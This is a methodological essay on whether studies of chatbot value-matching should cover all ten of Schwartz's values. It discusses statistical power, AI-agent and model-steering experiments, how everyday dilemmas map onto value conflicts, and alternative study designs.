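Covering all ten values leaves a smaller sample for each one. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect on one contrast, dividing the same participants among ten leaves only about a 14% chance of detecting the same effect on each. Even if all ten values worked equally well, the experimenter should expect only one or two significant results, and might wrongly conclude that most values don't matter. The opposite mistake is also easy to make, because if no value had any effect, ten separate tests at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one significant result 40% of the time. A statistical model that estimates the average effect and the variation between values together avoids both mistakes, because it doesn't test each value separately. But it can't make up for having too few participants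 to draw conclusions about a particular value, such as tradition or hedonism.

### Evidence from people and from models

The most direct evidence that values change together in people comes from *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio and colleagues, 2009). In its first experiment, changing one set of values raised the importance of compatible values, lowered that of opposing ones and left those at right angles unchanged, as the circle implies. Later experiments found the same pattern in behaviour after priming values, or bringing them to mind indirectly. Priming achievement made people do better at puzzles and help the experimenter less, while priming benevolence did the reverse.

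The last result would be valuable evidence if it is reliable, because it involves conduct and concerns the same conflict as the choice between a promotion and a friend. But several well-known priming effects in social psychology failed when other teams repeated the experiments, which is a reason to put more weight on the first experiment. Even that experiment supports only the general shape of the circle. It found that opposing values fall when one rises, which does not show that two neighbouring values have the same effect on what people do. The same goes for the conversations about Reddit dilemmas, where a rotation described the average change almost perfectly, but only for four groups of values.

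Two studies of AI systems covered more of the circle. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents. Each day, the agents chose one of three factories to work in, shared its output and used about one unit of resources each to stay alive. They could also send messages, give resources away, attack one another or invest in a new resident. In the main experiment, the researchers gave every agent the same instruction, to hold or reject one of the ten values. They ran each of these 20 conditions three times and measured the average population over each run.

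Neighbouring values had different effects. Security, tradition and conformity all belong to conservation, but a community told to value security did better than one told to reject it, a community told to value tradition did worse, and conformity made almost no difference. If researchers had picked one of the three to represent conservation, their conclusion would have depended on which one they picked.

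Power also did not fit the formula, which predicts that moving to the opposite pole reverses an effect. Telling all the agents to value power kept the population low, but telling half of them to reject power also made the community more fragile. The gap between its stable size and the size below which it tended to collapse shrank from 19.0 residents to 11.2. In one run, agents with no desire for power enforced equality so strictly that nobody had much reason to expand.

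This is limited evidence for separate effects. Each condition had only three runs, which is few for a system in which small accidents can grow. Resources were scarce by design, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes benevolence more necessary for survival than it would be elsewhere. The instructions also mixed values. For example, the instruction to reject self-direction told agents to prioritise obedience, tradition and the security of established norms. A difference between two conditions may therefore come from the wording or from a value other than the one in the label.

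Zhang and colleagues checked the instructions by giving the models questionnaires. For each target value, they used correlations from human data to list which other values should move with it and which should move against it, then calculated the share that moved in the expected direction. Across three models and two questionnaires, this consistency score ranged from 0.47 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score would be about 0.5 if each related value rose or fell at random, and near 1 if the models closely followed Schwartz's circle of values. The instructions reliably changed the target value, but on this measure they did not move the rest of the circle along with it. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless call the scores high and conclude that the changes largely follow Schwartz's theory.

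Part of the reason may be that some scores were already near the maximum. Without any instruction, GPT-4o scored 5.6 out of 6 on self-direction and 5.5 on benevolence, so these scores could hardly rise when theory predicted an increase. This ceiling also makes the treatments' effects unequal in size. On one questionnaire, the instruction to value benevolence moved the score by 9% of the scale, and the instruction to reject it moved the score by 85%.

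In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) tested how far steering a model towards or away from one value changes the others. They wrote 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries and generated actions that express or suppress each of 56 specific values, which they grouped into Schwartz's ten. Four models judged the actions before and after seeing examples of decisions that consistently favoured or rejected a target value. Chen and Shen then correlated the shifts in each pair of values across the test items and combined the correlations into one score, which is higher when values move together more.

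The scores were between 0.09 and 0.15 for every target value. If each value's correlation with itself is left out, the published formula gives three times the typical correlation between two values. The shifts in different values therefore correlated at only about 0.03 to 0.05 in either direction. With 1,000 test items, unrelated shifts would typically correlate at about 0.03 by chance.

Chen and Shen reach a stronger conclusion, that the joint shifts recover Schwartz's circle. Their evidence is that the values with the strongest links to others, often conformity, tradition and security, lie next to one another. But the circle is a claim about which values rise together and which move in opposite directions, and a score that ignores the direction of the links can't test it. They also report in an appendix that strong links often connect distant parts of the circle. And they steered only six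 of the ten values, leaving out achievement, self-direction, tradition and conformity.

In people, a value's position on the circle accounts for most of its relations with other variables, and changing one value seems to shift others in the expected directions. Researchers who changed one value in a model have found little sign of such a structure, though newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. No experiment has yet compared the effects on people of ten chatbots that each promote a different one of the ten values.

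It makes sense to measure all ten values even in a study that manipulates only two, because measuring them doesn't require dividing the sample. Measuring them in every chatbot takes little effort, since a model can answer a long questionnaire many times, and it would show whether a chatbot told to value benevolence has also become less ambitious or more traditional. Measuring them in every participant takes a few minutes.

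### Which values conflict in everyday dilemmas

A list of ten values is also not a list of conflicts. In most of the 45 pairs, the two values are not opposed.

| Relation between the two values | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite poles of one axis | 10 | Benevolence and achievement |
| Groups at right angles | 20 | Benevolence and security |
| Same group | 6 | Benevolence and universalism |
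| Hedonism and any other value | 9 | Hedonism and conformity |

Park and colleagues show how often such pairs come up. To find material for their study of advisors, they took 200 everyday dilemmas from an existing benchmark, with expert descriptions of what each dilemma is about. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 read these descriptions and assigned one value to each option. The researchers excluded hedonism because it lies between two groups, which left nine values and 36 pairs.

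GPT-5.5 placed the two options at opposite poles of an axis in 57 dilemmas, and Claude did so in 49. The two models agreed on the axis, or that there was none, in 172 of the 200 cases. Most of the dilemmas without opposite poles set benevolence against another value, with security in 42, self-direction in 22 and universalism in 22. For example, someone might have to weigh care for one person against the family's stability or fairness to everyone.

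Between 25% and 29% of the conflicts are between opposite poles, which is close to the 28% expected from random pairing (10 of the 36 pairs). The everyday dilemmas in this collection therefore don't concentrate on the conflicts that Schwartz's theory treats as sharpest. The figure depends on a forced choice of one value per option, and the benchmark is a collection of moral problems, not a record of what people ask chatbots. Decisions about what to buy or how to spend a weekend might involve hedonism and stimulation much more often.

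Park and colleagues had good reason to discard most of the 200 dilemmas, because replies that use two compatible values to justify the same option sound much alike. They kept only the 18 dilemmas for which both models named the same pair of values, rated the fit as high, and judged the dilemma realistic and open to reasonable disagreement. Further checks by a model and by human annotators reduced the number, and the researchers chose the final eight. These cover six values and four of the ten opposite-pole pairs, leaving out power, tradition, stimulation and hedonism.

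The most common conflict is between security, at 180° on the circle, and benevolence, at 90°. Going from security to benevolence means moving half the length of each axis. If effects follow the circle, a match on this pair should raise trust by the average of the effects on the two full axes.

The direction of this move, 45°, is also roughly the direction of liberal against conservative opinion in the United States. On the strictest version of the circle, an American political experiment, if it could remove party loyalty, would therefore be a better guide to the most common everyday conflict than to the choice between a promotion and a friend. This doesn't follow if values have effects of their own. Benevolence had no significant effect on the Italian vote once the other values were held constant, and a chatbot that argues for equality may have little in common with one that puts a sick relative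 before a steady routine.

### Four designs with the same number of participants

The best way to divide a fixed number of participants among contrasts depends on the claim. Suppose 1,200 people each talk to one chatbot and then rate their trust in it. Half talk to a chatbot that matches their values, and ratings vary between people with a standard deviation of 1 point. As before, effects vary between contrasts by 0.20 points, and the contrasts are unrelated. The table gives the standard error for a single contrast and then for the average the researcher wants to estimate, including the variation between contrasts.

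| Design | Error for one contrast | Error for the average | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contrast, many dilemmas | 0.06 | 0.21 | A match on this contrast matters across situations |
| One contrast on each axis | 0.08 | 0.15 | A match matters on both axes |
| Ten opposite-pole pairs | 0.18 | 0.09 | A match matters on average when values clearly oppose each other |
| Pairs in proportion to daily life | 0.13 for the commonest pair | 0.06 | A match matters on average in everyday dilemmas |

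Using many dilemmas on one contrast is the best way to study that contrast. If benevolence and achievement conflict in 40 different stories, the result cannot be due to the details of any single story. The 0.21 in the table applies only if the researcher makes a claim about values in general.

Testing one contrast on each axis is the way to find out with the least work whether the contrast between self-interest and concern for others works differently from the one between independence and order. The errors are small enough that a moderate effect on either axis would be detectable. Effects for the other values must be inferred, and how reliable those inferences are depends on how accurate the circular model of values is.

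The ten opposite-pole pairs give a better estimate of the average effect and the first real estimate of how much effects vary. But with an error of 0.18 for each pair, the study can detect only large exceptions. The error of 0.09 for the average is also too low, because the pairs overlap. Self-direction appears in three of them and benevolence in two, so an oddity in how the chatbot expresses benevolence would affect two results. Pairs with power again produce uneven groups, since few people rank power above benevolence.

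Sampling pairs as often as they occur gives the most precise average in the table, because it covers a known mixture of dilemmas and no pair in that mixture is missing. (The table's error figure leaves out variation between dilemmas, which would add little with 200 of them.) The average describes common conflicts well but rare ones hardly at all. At the benchmark's rates, about 250 of the 1,200 participants would get benevolence against security, while a pair that makes up 1% of dilemmas would get 12 participants and an error of 0.58 points. Matches are also harder to manipulate in this design, because someone who ranks benevolence barely above universalism may not notice which of the two a chatbot prefers. A small average could therefore mean either that matches matter little in daily life or that participants did not notice them.

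A compromise would be to test one contrast on each axis and add benevolence against security. With 400 people for each of the three, the error per contrast is 0.10 points. The first two results predict the third, so this design tests the circle, unlike a two-contrast study. It also covers the most common conflict in the benchmark. If matches raised trust by 0.6 points on the openness axis and not at all on the other, the circle would imply a gain of 0.3 for the third pair. A result near zero or 0.6 would be a good reason to test more values separately. A result near 0.3 would weaken the case for testing all ten, though there could still be exceptions elsewhere.

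Covering all ten values therefore widens generalisation when the claim is about values in general, the effects differ from what the circle of values predicts, and the sample is large enough to estimate how much the effects vary between values. It mostly adds experimental conditions when the chatbots for neighbouring values sound alike, or when the study is too small to give a usable estimate for any single value.

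### What a longer list leaves open

Even a single value can combine parts that are only weakly related. Zhang and colleagues reproduce a table by Schwartz and Cieciuch of correlations between the 19 narrower values, pooled over 49 cultural groups. Two parts of universalism, tolerance and concern for nature, correlate at only 0.14. Tolerance correlates about as strongly with the caring part of benevolence (0.16), while concern for nature is unrelated to it (−0.03). A chatbot that expresses universalism by defending forests may appeal to different people from one that defends minorities, so an experiment that uses only one of them tests only part of universalism. Using the 19 narrower values would separate these two parts, but it would also divide the sample further.

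Culture matters at least as much. Rudnev and colleagues found that in poorer countries people's values come close to forming a single line from personal to social focus, so covering all ten values there would capture little more than one dimension. Suppose the effect of a match varies by 0.20 points between countries and by the same amount between contrasts. With enough participants to ignore sampling error, ten contrasts in one country would leave an uncertainty of 0.21 points about the overall average, while four contrasts in each of three countries would leave 0.15. The second plan covers fewer values but gives a more general result, and it needs only two more combinations of contrast and country. Park and colleagues recruited only in the United States and Britain, so adding a third country might be more useful to them than adding the six missing pairs.

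A list of values also leaves out the stakes of a decision. Participants in that study chose advisors for imaginary dilemmas, and their choices had no consequences for them. Someone who likes a chatbot's caring reasons for charging a friend a fee may feel differently when the friend is real. Repeating two of the existing dilemmas with real money or a real message would show whether this happens, whereas adding dilemmas about power or tradition would not.

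Results can also depend on what the researcher measures, even when the values stay the same. Park and colleagues found an exploratory link between strong priorities and refusing AI help, but its strength varied with the advisor's role. The correlation was 0.29 for drafting a message, 0.23 for giving advice, and 0.14, which was not statistically significant, for acting on the participant's behalf. A study that measured only advice would have reached a different conclusion about the same people than one that measured only delegation, and testing all ten values would not have resolved the disagreement.
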